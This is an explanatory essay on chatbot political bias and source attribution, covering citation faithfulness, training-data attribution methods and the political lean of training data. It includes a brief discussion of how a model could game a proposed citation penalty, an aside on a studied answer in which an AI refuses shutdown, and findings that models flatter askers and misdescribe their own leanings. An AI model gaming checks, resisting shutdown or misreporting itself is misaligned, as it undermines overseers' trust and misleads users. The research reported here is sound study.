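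Hagar's result still doesn't prove that the models favoured articles for their politics. Most of the articles came from pages that real AI systems had cited, but three of the five questions had too few right-leaning ones, so Hagar found five of the 15 right-leaning articles through a separate search. Some of those five may have answered the question less well, and with so few questions, a few weak articles could make a noticeable difference.

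The rest of the experiment avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question with the same articles. Hagar added one sentence about the user to the model's input, as a chatbot's memory feature might. When the sentence named an outlet the user liked to read, that outlet appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. When it identified the user as a Republican, the balance moved right by 0.125, equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one answer in five. The shift for a Democrat was smaller and not statistically significant. A sentence about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

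Another version of the remembered sentence said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Claude Opus 5.5 then cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited such an article. Some of Claude's answers may have mentioned the article to refute it, but the remembered sentence still changed what the user would see.

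Citations don't show these changes. Two people could ask the same question and get different sources, each correctly cited, without learning that a remembered preference had affected which sources the chatbot chose. To disclose this, the chatbot would have to mention the remembered sentence as well as the articles.

### What could make citations more faithful?

What a citation can show depends partly on when the system finds the source. Some systems write an answer first and then search for pages that support it. Others search, write an answer from the results, and then run a second, independent search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues regard both designs as unfaithful by construction, because the system finds the cited pages only after it has written the answer. A model that cites documents as it writes can be faithful, but the experiment with Command R+ shows that it may not be.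 Wallat and colleagues also mention work by Slobodkin and others on a system that chooses its source passages before it writes. Choosing passages first makes it harder to attach a convenient source afterwards, but the model could still choose passages that suit a view it already holds.

Another approach is to measure which documents affected the answer instead of relying on the model's own citations. A program can remove parts of the input one at a time and record how the output changes. Van Dort and Heuss consider such methods a stronger basis for claims of faithfulness, but point out that they are often expensive, need full access to the model and can miss subtle influences. As with the layers that shape an answer, removing one document at a time can also miss a source that another duplicates. (Tracing an answer to training documents is a separate and harder problem.)

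Training could also reward faithful citation directly. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words from a model's answer in an uncited passage during training, and penalising the model if it then cites that passage instead. They didn't train a model this way, so the benefit is unknown. A simple program could apply the penalty, without another model as judge. However, they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained with that design could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore the last few words. It would then pass the test while still choosing its citations after writing the answer. To prevent this, developers would have to vary where they plant the words, and also alter facts in the cited passages to see whether the answers change.

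## Can an answer be traced back to the training data?

When a chatbot cites a web page, the page is in its input, so a researcher can change the page and see whether the answer changes. But much of what a chatbot writes about rent caps depends on its training data, and seeing the effect of a change to that data requires training the model again. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate, with less computation, which training documents an answer came from.

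### Why a model has no record of its sources

Training makes a huge number of small adjustments to a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers. For each batch of text, a program measures how badly the model predicted each next word and shifts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Every batch changes the same parameters, and the finished model contains only their final values, with no record of which document moved which parameter, much as a bank balance doesn't show which deposits produced it.

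When a language model writes that rent caps discourage building, it calculates each word from its trained parameters and the text in its input. It would produce the sentence "I learned this from an economics textbook" in the same way. The model may have learned that textbooks often contain such arguments, but it can't look up whether it learned this one from a textbook.

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of their knowledge. They trained a model to associate each document's contents with an identifier, and then to give that identifier when asked for a source. This worked on synthetic data, but developers have to build it into the training, so it doesn't help with existing models. For those, researchers use training data attribution, a group of methods that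 estimate which training documents contributed to an output.

### Searching for the same words

The simplest method is to search the training data for the answer's exact words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes the models' training data. For one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The tool works in five steps:

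1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer. To score a stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores and survive.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more.
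4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, using a standard formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight.

Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would be too slow. Liu and colleagues therefore sort every position in the training data by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. The longest match for a phrase must then be next to the place where the phrase would go, so the tool needs only one lookup for each starting point in the answer. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

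A match proves little more than that the training data contained those words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The model could have put the same words together without that document, and if ten documents contain a phrase, the match gives no reason to credit one over the others. Matches are most informative for unusual details, such as the misprinted vacancy rate in the city's housing report.

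The absence of a match proves even less. Suppose a model learned an argument from this sentence:

> Rent ceilings choke off new construction, because builders cannot recover their costs.

The model then writes:

> If a city limits what landlords may charge, developers will put up fewer flats.

The two sentences make the same argument but share no words, so text matching can't link them. It might instead match the answer to a leaflet about parking that says "If a city limits what garages may charge, drivers save money." The leaflet shares five consecutive words with the answer but argues for price limits.

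Researchers who trace computer code have the same difficulty. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, describe exact matching as "highly sensitive to noise". Their tool also handles code with renamed variables. They exclude code that does the same job but is written differently, because the model may have generalised from many sources, in which case no single source is correct. Most arguments about rent caps probably have no single correct source either.

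### Estimating what a document changed

Influence functions don't depend on shared words. They estimate how an output would change if the training data contained one more copy of a document, without retraining the model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The formula is:

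influence of document z on output f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the model's parameters after training.
- f(θ) is a measurement of the output, such as the log-probability of the sentence "rent caps discourage building". Its gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how much f would change if each parameter rose slightly. The ᵀ is notation for multiplying this list with the rest of the formula to get a single number.
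- L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, which is high when the model predicts the document's words badly. ∇L(z, θ) lists how the loss would change with each parameter. Training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, reduces the document's effect on parameters that the rest of the data holds firmly in place.

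If a model has a single parameter, the gradient of f is 2, the gradient of the document's loss is −3 and H is 4, then the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. Dividing this by the number of training documents gives the effect of one extra copy of the document. With 1,000 documents, the log-probability rises by 0.0015, which makes the sentence about 0.15% more likely.

Influence functions can find documents that text matching would miss. Grosse and colleagues examined an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were mostly unrelated to it; one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top result shared the answer's theme but few of its words. It was a science-fiction passage in which a computer called Hal pleads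 with its crew to stay.

In general, though, they found that influence was spread over many documents. They also found that a document had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. If a model was asked about rent caps and answered that builders would leave town, a document that mentioned builders leaving before it mentioned rent caps might therefore show almost no influence.

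A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a unique minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, and a large model may have many. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their estimates as describing how the finished model would respond to a little extra weight on the document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs, rather than how the model would have turned out without the document. H is also far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

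The obvious test is to remove documents and retrain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model with sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and one without them. For the facts that only the full model had learned, they then checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences.

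With the best method, only 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, when the training data was a collection of openly licensed text, and 26% when it was Wikipedia. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one half. These results are far better than chance, because the methods ranked about five million sentences. A sentence about Paris alone may also have helped the model, but most of the list would be useless to a reader looking for the source of the fact.

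The retraining also showed that removing a fact is hard. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts covered reasonably well in its training data. The model trained without the supporting sentences still learned about 400 of those facts. The filter probably missed some sentences, and the model could have inferred some facts from related ones. In either case, the model didn't need any single document to learn those facts, and this should be even more common for a stock argument about rents.

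*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant documents make attribution worse, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. Answers from larger models may be easier to trace, though. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the gap between the documents that influence an answer and those that state the fact narrows as models get larger.

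### Comparing meanings

A third approach is to search for documents that resemble the answer in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can also use the internal values that the traced model produces when it processes a document. Either method could match "rent ceilings choke off new construction" with "developers will put up fewer flats".

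In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this approach on documents whose facts the models could have learned nowhere else. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events, and further trained nine models on these articles and reworded versions of them. They then asked the models about the articles and checked whether various methods could find the right article. To make this harder, they disguised some of the questions and added decoys that kept an article's topic, name and style but removed or altered the facts needed for the answer.

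The best ordinary search method put a correct document in its top ten for 37.3% of answers. Adding evidence from the models' internal values raised this to 42.3%. A program that Li and colleagues trained on answers with known sources reached 52.2%. Even the best method failed nearly half the time, even though it searched only a few thousand articles instead of billions. It also needed examples of answers with known sources, which nobody has for the ordinary pretraining of a large model.

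Similarity scores can find likely sources for an answer but can't show that any of them affected it, which is the weakness Skinner saw in histories of ideas. The scores don't depend on the chatbot at all. An embedding model gives the same score to two pamphlets with the same text, even if only one of them was in the training data.

### Choosing the method to suit the answer

The separate weaknesses of the different kinds of method would matter less if they usually picked the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether they do, using 12 methods from four families based on gradients (including influence functions), the model's internal values, embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five tasks (general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and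 tracing facts) and compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task.

Methods from different families agreed very little, and the rankings from gradient-based and embedding-based methods had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also ran an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. The predictions were consistently more than 75% accurate only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, accuracy exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used embeddings. The pattern was much the same for all the models.

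Even methods in the same family agreed only moderately on the full ranking. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that each family captures a different kind of influence. Their study doesn't establish which family is right, because they compared the methods with one another and not with the results of retraining. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was about political opinions. But opinions have more possible sources than facts do, so there is little reason to expect the methods to agree more about them.

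Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit the disagreement between methods by choosing the one that supports their claim. Suppose the landlords' association wants its chatbot's answer to look impartial. Text matching links the answer to the city's housing report, embeddings link it to an economics textbook, and influence functions link it to a landlords' newsletter. The association could publish only the textbook result and describe that method accurately, and readers would not know that another method had linked the answer to the newsletter. A developer could make this harder by choosing the method before seeing any results and by also publishing results from the other families of methods.

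### How political is the training data?

It's much easier to describe the training data as a whole than to trace one answer to it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three families of models whose training data doesn't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. (They first posted the paper in September 2025 and have since revised it, and the figures here come from the revision.)

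They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main pretraining dataset and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out the parts devoted to code and maths. They processed one small dataset in full. After removing documents that weren't in English, they had two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, label each document left, right or neutral. If one model chose left or right and the other chose neutral, they used the left or right label. If the models chose opposite sides, they used Gemma's label.

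| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
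| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training on example answers | 144,927 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training on preferences | 223,736 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

More than 90% of every dataset was neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six. The post-training data had fewer political documents and a stronger left lean. The figure for the DPO mix is hard to interpret because DPO contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones, and a rejected left-leaning answer would push the model away from the left.

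Language models labelled the documents, so the counts depend on how accurate those labels are. Ceron and colleagues checked the models against 2,923 news articles labelled by people. The models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 political documents from OLMo's own training data, they correctly identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. The counts probably understate how far the data leans left. If the rates for news articles held for Dolma 3, its ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would rise from 1.77 to about 2.25.

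Wrongly labelled neutral documents are a bigger worry, because neutral documents are so common. If 2% of those in Dolma 3 got a political label by mistake, those mistakes would make up about a third of all its political labels. If they were split evenly between left and right, they would make the lean look smaller than it is, but if nearly all of them were "left", they could produce Dolma 3's lean on their own. That seems unlikely, since on the news articles wrong "left" labels only slightly outnumbered wrong "right" ones, by about 140 to 120.

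Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from well-known American news outlets, which they describe as a check that doesn't need a classifier. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80% and 86% of these documents in the three datasets that record web addresses. But the count included only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, so the check isn't fully independent of it. Also, 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning, so their share of documents is close to what it would be if every outlet supplied the same number. The result suggests that the lean comes from the supply of popular news online, not from developers' choices.

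### Does the data explain the models' views?

To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues measured both on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, environmental protection and free-market economics. For the data, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled whether each document supported or opposed a policy:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents)

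RefinedWeb, for example, had 658 documents in favour of expanding the welfare state and 310 against, which gives a stance of 0.36. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to the models in 72 ways, asked for 30 answers to each version, and averaged the answers into a score between −1 and 1.

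Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with the stances in their training data. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.96 for OLMo 3, 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with there being no relationship. Five of the seven correlations in the average come from OLMo 3, because the researchers tested it at several stages of training. Giving each model family equal weight would lower the average to 0.82.

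Eight issues are very few, and they aren't independent tests. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four of the issues and the right-wing position on the other four, so any model that leans left throughout will correlate strongly with any dataset that leans left throughout. A program that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal strength would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, slightly higher than Falcon 2's. The correlations therefore mainly show that the models and the data lean the same way, which is a much weaker finding than a match issue by issue. There is a little evidence of a closer match, since both the data and most of the models had only weak stances on law and order.

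The datasets are also too similar to show which one a model learned from. Stances in the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Falcon 2's answers would probably match OLMo 3's data about as well as they match Falcon 2's own. A better test would be whether each model's answers match its own training data more closely than the other models' data, but the published correlations compare each model only with its own data.

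Ceron and colleagues describe their results as "associative rather than causal". They did find that OLMo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, so post-training is unlikely to have created the lean, although it may have strengthened it. To show that the pretraining data caused the lean, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of political text and compare their answers.

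Evidence on state-controlled media strengthens the case that training data affects political answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies that governments which control the media already influence models through the training data. In two of the studies, commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Chinese-language training text is a plausible cause, but these two studies alone can't rule out others, such as differences in post-training between languages.

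### From a whole model to one answer

How much anyone can check depends on what the developer publishes. OLMo 3 is the most open of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied, and the only one for which they had post-training data and intermediate versions. Pythia's pretraining data is public, but the model has no post-trained version. For Falcon 2 they analysed RefinedWeb, but they list books, Reddit and scientific papers as training data too. SmolLM3, Marin and Apertus also have documented pretraining data, some of which they share with OLMo 3, so findings about one of these models may partly apply to the others.

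Most people use chatbots whose developers keep the training data private. Outsiders can't search that data for a phrase, sample its politics or calculate a document's influence. They can only study the answers, as in the Chinese and English comparison. The developers could do much more. Liu and colleagues point out that OLMoTrace would work on any model for a company that has the full training data. The company could show users which phrases appear in its data without releasing all of it, though users would have to trust that the search was complete.

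With open data, a developer can make accurate statements about a whole model, such as "in a sample of this model's main pretraining data, a classifier found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one." The developer could reasonably add that the data probably contributed to the model's general lean. Neither statement identifies the source of a particular answer. For example, the chatbot's advice against a strict rent cap is closer to free-market economics, which more documents in these datasets oppose than support. The advice might come from the documents that support free-market economics, from left-leaning economists who dislike rent caps, or from general material about prices. No current method can reliably determine which.

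## Do models describe their own political leaning correctly?

People who want to know a chatbot's politics are more likely to ask it than to see a count of the left- and right-leaning documents in its training data. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of how ChatGPT's answers vary with a user's apparent politics, reports that ChatGPT says it holds no political views when asked. The study also cites several others that found a left-leaning tendency in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's reply and these findings can both be right, because "view" has more than one meaning.

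### Two meanings of "no political views"

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot in 100 separate conversations whether cities should cap rents. The chatbot argues against caps in 80 of them, argues for caps in 5 and sets out both sides in 15. When the researcher then asks about its politics, it replies that it has no political views.

The reply may well be true if a "view" means a conviction that someone holds and might vote on, and counting answers can't settle that. It is false, at least about rents, if a "view" means a tendency to take one side. The second meaning matters more to readers because the tendency affects what they are told. The reply is misleading if it makes the 80 one-sided answers look like neutral summaries. A more informative reply would be "I have no personal stake in this, but I usually argue against rent caps," which a researcher could check.

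*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the second meaning, treating a model's ideology as a pattern in the positions it expresses. It also cites research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views. A chatbot could likewise reliably oppose rent caps without having a general leaning to report.

### Answering as a centrist

Researchers often measure general political leaning with the Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Its economic (left-right) and social (libertarian-authoritarian) scores run from −10 to 10.

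In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the results over hundreds of combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order, since any of these can change a model's answers. The models took the test without a role and in several roles, including a centrist.

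A model that can tell its default answers lean left should give fewer left-leaning answers when asked to answer as a centrist. The table shows percentages for the economic questions. A model that ignored the content of the statements would score 50% in the first two columns.

| Model | Left-leaning answers, default | Left-leaning answers, as centrist | "Strongly" answers, default | "Strongly" answers, as centrist |
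| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71 | 64 | 61 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61 | 59 | 52 | 19 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67 | 64 | 67 | 41 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 79 | 76 |

The larger models mostly stayed on the same side and replaced "strongly agree" with "agree". Their share of libertarian answers on the social questions hardly changed. Debevc and colleagues infer that models "perceive" their default stance as centrist, even though the test places it on the libertarian left.

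The models could change sides when asked to play a role. Gemma 3 12B's economic score was −2.73 by default, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. But the test may be at fault, rather than the models' idea of a centrist. One of its statements asserts racial superiority, and disagreeing with it counts as libertarian. Most centrist voters would disagree, so an accurate imitation of one should score somewhat libertarian. Debevc and colleagues also warn that a score of zero needn't match the average voter anywhere. Giving the same test to people who call themselves centrists would show how much of the discrepancy is the models' mistake.

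The experiment is also indirect, because nobody asked the models where they stood. A direct test would be to ask each model, in a fresh conversation, to place itself on the two scales, and then compare its reply with its scores. Asking each model to predict its own answers would be even better, with questions such as "If someone asks you about rent caps, which side will you take?", because a prediction about a specific question leaves less room for argument about where the centre is.

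### Self-descriptions outside politics

Studies of personality have compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour more directly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), one of the larger comparisons, turned statements from personality questionnaires into practical situations and tested 25 models on both. The models that claimed more of a trait were often not the ones that showed more of it. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that post-training gives models stable, coherent self-descriptions that only weakly predict their behaviour.

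*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When models completed a detailed questionnaire and had their behaviour tested in the same session, their behaviour matched their self-descriptions about as well as people's actions typically match their stated intentions. But within a single session, a model can read what it has written about itself and act accordingly. When the researchers used separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but held up for honesty.

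None of this work tested political leanings, which may be easier or harder for a model to describe than its personality. The sycophancy result is still a reason for caution, because a model's political answers depend heavily on who seems to be asking.

### Is there one leaning to report?

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) is based on 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The study used the Political Compass and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

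The researchers then took the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans and added a sentence before each one: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the user was a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up with 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

| Stated asker | Answers closer to Democrats' than Republicans' (range across models) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
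| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

According to the paper's abstract, all six models moved right of centre for the conservative. That is true of the survey questions, but on the Political Compass GPT-4o moved towards the centre and stayed left of it.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models' default lean is partly an adaptation to the person they assume is asking. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, and they may assume that such people want left-leaning answers. In line with this, introducing the asker as an academic auditor changed the share of Democratic answers by no more than 5 percentage points. However, the lean could also produce this expectation, because a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct may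 assume that a researcher wants the correct answer.

The size of the shift is also hard to interpret, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request for a conservative Republican's view, and some models may have answered in that role. A version that introduced the askers as researchers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

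Shifts to the right were about eight times as large as shifts to the left, but models that already side with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions have little room to move left. The models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign of adaptation. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only six models and each shift is measured from the model's starting position. Models that ended up in similar places would therefore produce such a correlation automatically.

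Users don't have to announce their politics to get different answers. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They use the term "ideological mimicry" for shifts towards the position that a user's message conveys, and they looked for it in three ways:

- They changed loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and left the rest of the question alone.
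- They changed the premise, for example by stressing either the pressure that immigration puts on public services or its contribution to growth.
- They added a short biography of the user, including the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education.

On a five-point scale, opposing terms moved the models' stances apart by an average of 0.74 points, and opposing premises by 1.14. The result for terms is easier to interpret, because the multiple-choice version of the premise test had the models rate separate statements for and against. Someone can consistently agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps growth. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that this part of the result measures agreement with the statements as well as any change in policy stance.

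Changing the terms sometimes reversed the side a model took. This happened in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

Among the biographical details, only ideology had a large and consistent effect. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies. It failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones, so a model that declines political questions can still treat the two sides differently.

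These shifts were lopsided in the opposite direction from those in the audit. Compared with their answers to neutral survey questions, the models moved 0.74 points when a question's terms and premises favored the side that liberal users also pulled them towards, and 0.23 points when the wording favored the other side. The neutral questions were not reworded versions of the slanted ones, which may account for some of the imbalance. Still, the result suggests that models don't always move right more easily than left.

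An accurate self-description would therefore have to be conditional, for instance "I answer more like Democrats when I know nothing about the user, and I move towards users who tell me their politics." The description might also change with the user, so a model that tells a Republican "I lean right" could be correct about that conversation but wrong about most others.

### Developers and languages

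In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) measured models' leanings without asking them about politics. They had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. Each model then read each description it had written in a new conversation, without being told where it came from, and judged what the writer probably thought of the person.

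Models from Western companies rated people associated with equality, human rights and minorities relatively favourably, while models from Arab countries rated them lower. The divide was even clearer between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. In that comparison both the developer and the language differ, but Buyl and colleagues also found differences when they looked at each separately.

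Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was much more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with progressive values, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok. These were late-2024 models, so the order may have changed. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's.

The title claims more than the study shows, because Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the creators' ideology. They also acknowledge that they didn't identify the causes of the differences. A Chinese company may use more Chinese text, hire different raters or follow different laws, and any of these could produce the differences without anyone intending them.

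*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) disputes the claim about creators. The 66 models it tested were centre-left on a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and centrist on actual Swiss referendums, and the developer's country made no difference. Both results could hold if a developer's country mainly affects answers to questions about that country. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, provide some support for this. They asked nine models five questions about China, on subjects such as Tibet and the South China Sea. DeepSeek sided with China on all five, while the other eight models did so in only 3 of 40 cases.

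Language also seems to matter more for some questions than others. Debevc and colleagues found that switching among 14 languages often moved Political Compass scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale, too little to change the overall results. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), all five models stayed on the economic left in English, Spanish and French. But Alali and colleagues found that on disputes between countries, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. Of the five methods they tried for changing a model's stance, changing the language was the most effective.

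Across all 24 issues, stances stayed the same under every method in 118 of 216 (55%) combinations of model and issue. They call this substantial consistency, but nearly half the stances changed at least once. They also report that models almost always took a side. Many of the questions offered only two answers, such as "Russia" or "Ukraine", so this may not hold when users ask more open questions.

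### How much of the lean comes from the test?

There is good evidence that models lean left by default. Sakhawat and colleagues found this lean in most of their 26 models on three different questionnaires, and Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 had it even before post-training. Debevc and colleagues ruled out the simplest artefacts by reversing the order of the answers, which cancels out any preference for the first option or for a particular letter. Their larger models still leaned to the libertarian left, and more consistently than the smaller ones.

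The comparison with Pew's survey data is probably the most convincing, because it compares the models with real Democrats and Republicans instead of an arbitrary zero point. All six models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57% to 63% of the 1,540 questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 most partisan ones.

There is also strong evidence that tests help create the lean. Without the correction for order, a model that always chose the first answer, "strongly disagree", would get a social score of +4.36 and look distinctly authoritarian. When one of Debevc and colleagues' prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter", agreement with the statement on racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on a four-point scale. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering moved their economic scores left by about a third of a point, though the settings for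 the two modes also differed in other ways.

A score near zero can also make a model look moderate when its individual answers are not. Gemma 3 1B gave a "strongly" answer to 79% of the economic questions, but its answers leaned left and right equally often and cancelled out.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the method of a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers in that test contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even if the method exaggerates the lean, the questions alone can't explain GPT-5.5's score, because Gemini answered the same questions very differently.

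On balance, most models lean left when they answer standard questions from an unidentified user. The direction of the lean is much better established than its size, which depends on the questionnaire, the wording and the format. "I tend to lean left when I know nothing about you" would be a defensible self-description for many models, but "I am at −2.7 on the economic scale" would imply more precision than the tests have.

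### Choosing between their own articles

In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own writing instead of answering questionnaires. Seven models each wrote a Democratic, a Republican and a neutral article on each of 1,000 political topics. Each model then saw its own articles in random order, without being told what had prompted them, and chose the one it preferred. The table gives the percentage of choices for each kind of article.

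| Model | Democratic, when choosing between two partisan articles | Democratic, of three | Republican, of three | Neutral, of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 14B | 76 | 44 | 17 | 39 |
| GLM-4 9B | 74 | 48 | 15 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 49 | 12 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59 | 45 | 21 | 34 |
| Ministral 8B | 59 | 50 | 22 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 49 | 17 | 34 |
| Command R7B | 52 | 35 | 33 | 32 |

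Kennedy and colleagues conclude that all the models prefer Democratic positions. Command R7B's 52% is consistent with an even split, but most of the others show a clear preference. On economic topics, the models chose more evenly between socialist and capitalist articles, except for Qwen and GLM, which chose the socialist article 67% and 59% of the time, respectively.

These choices measure which articles the models prefer, not how accurately they label themselves. No model had to identify the Democratic article or describe its own leaning, so a model could choose Democratic articles every time and still wrongly call itself neutral. A model might also choose its Democratic articles because it writes them better than Republican ones. Having each model choose between another model's articles would help test this. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may choose differently.

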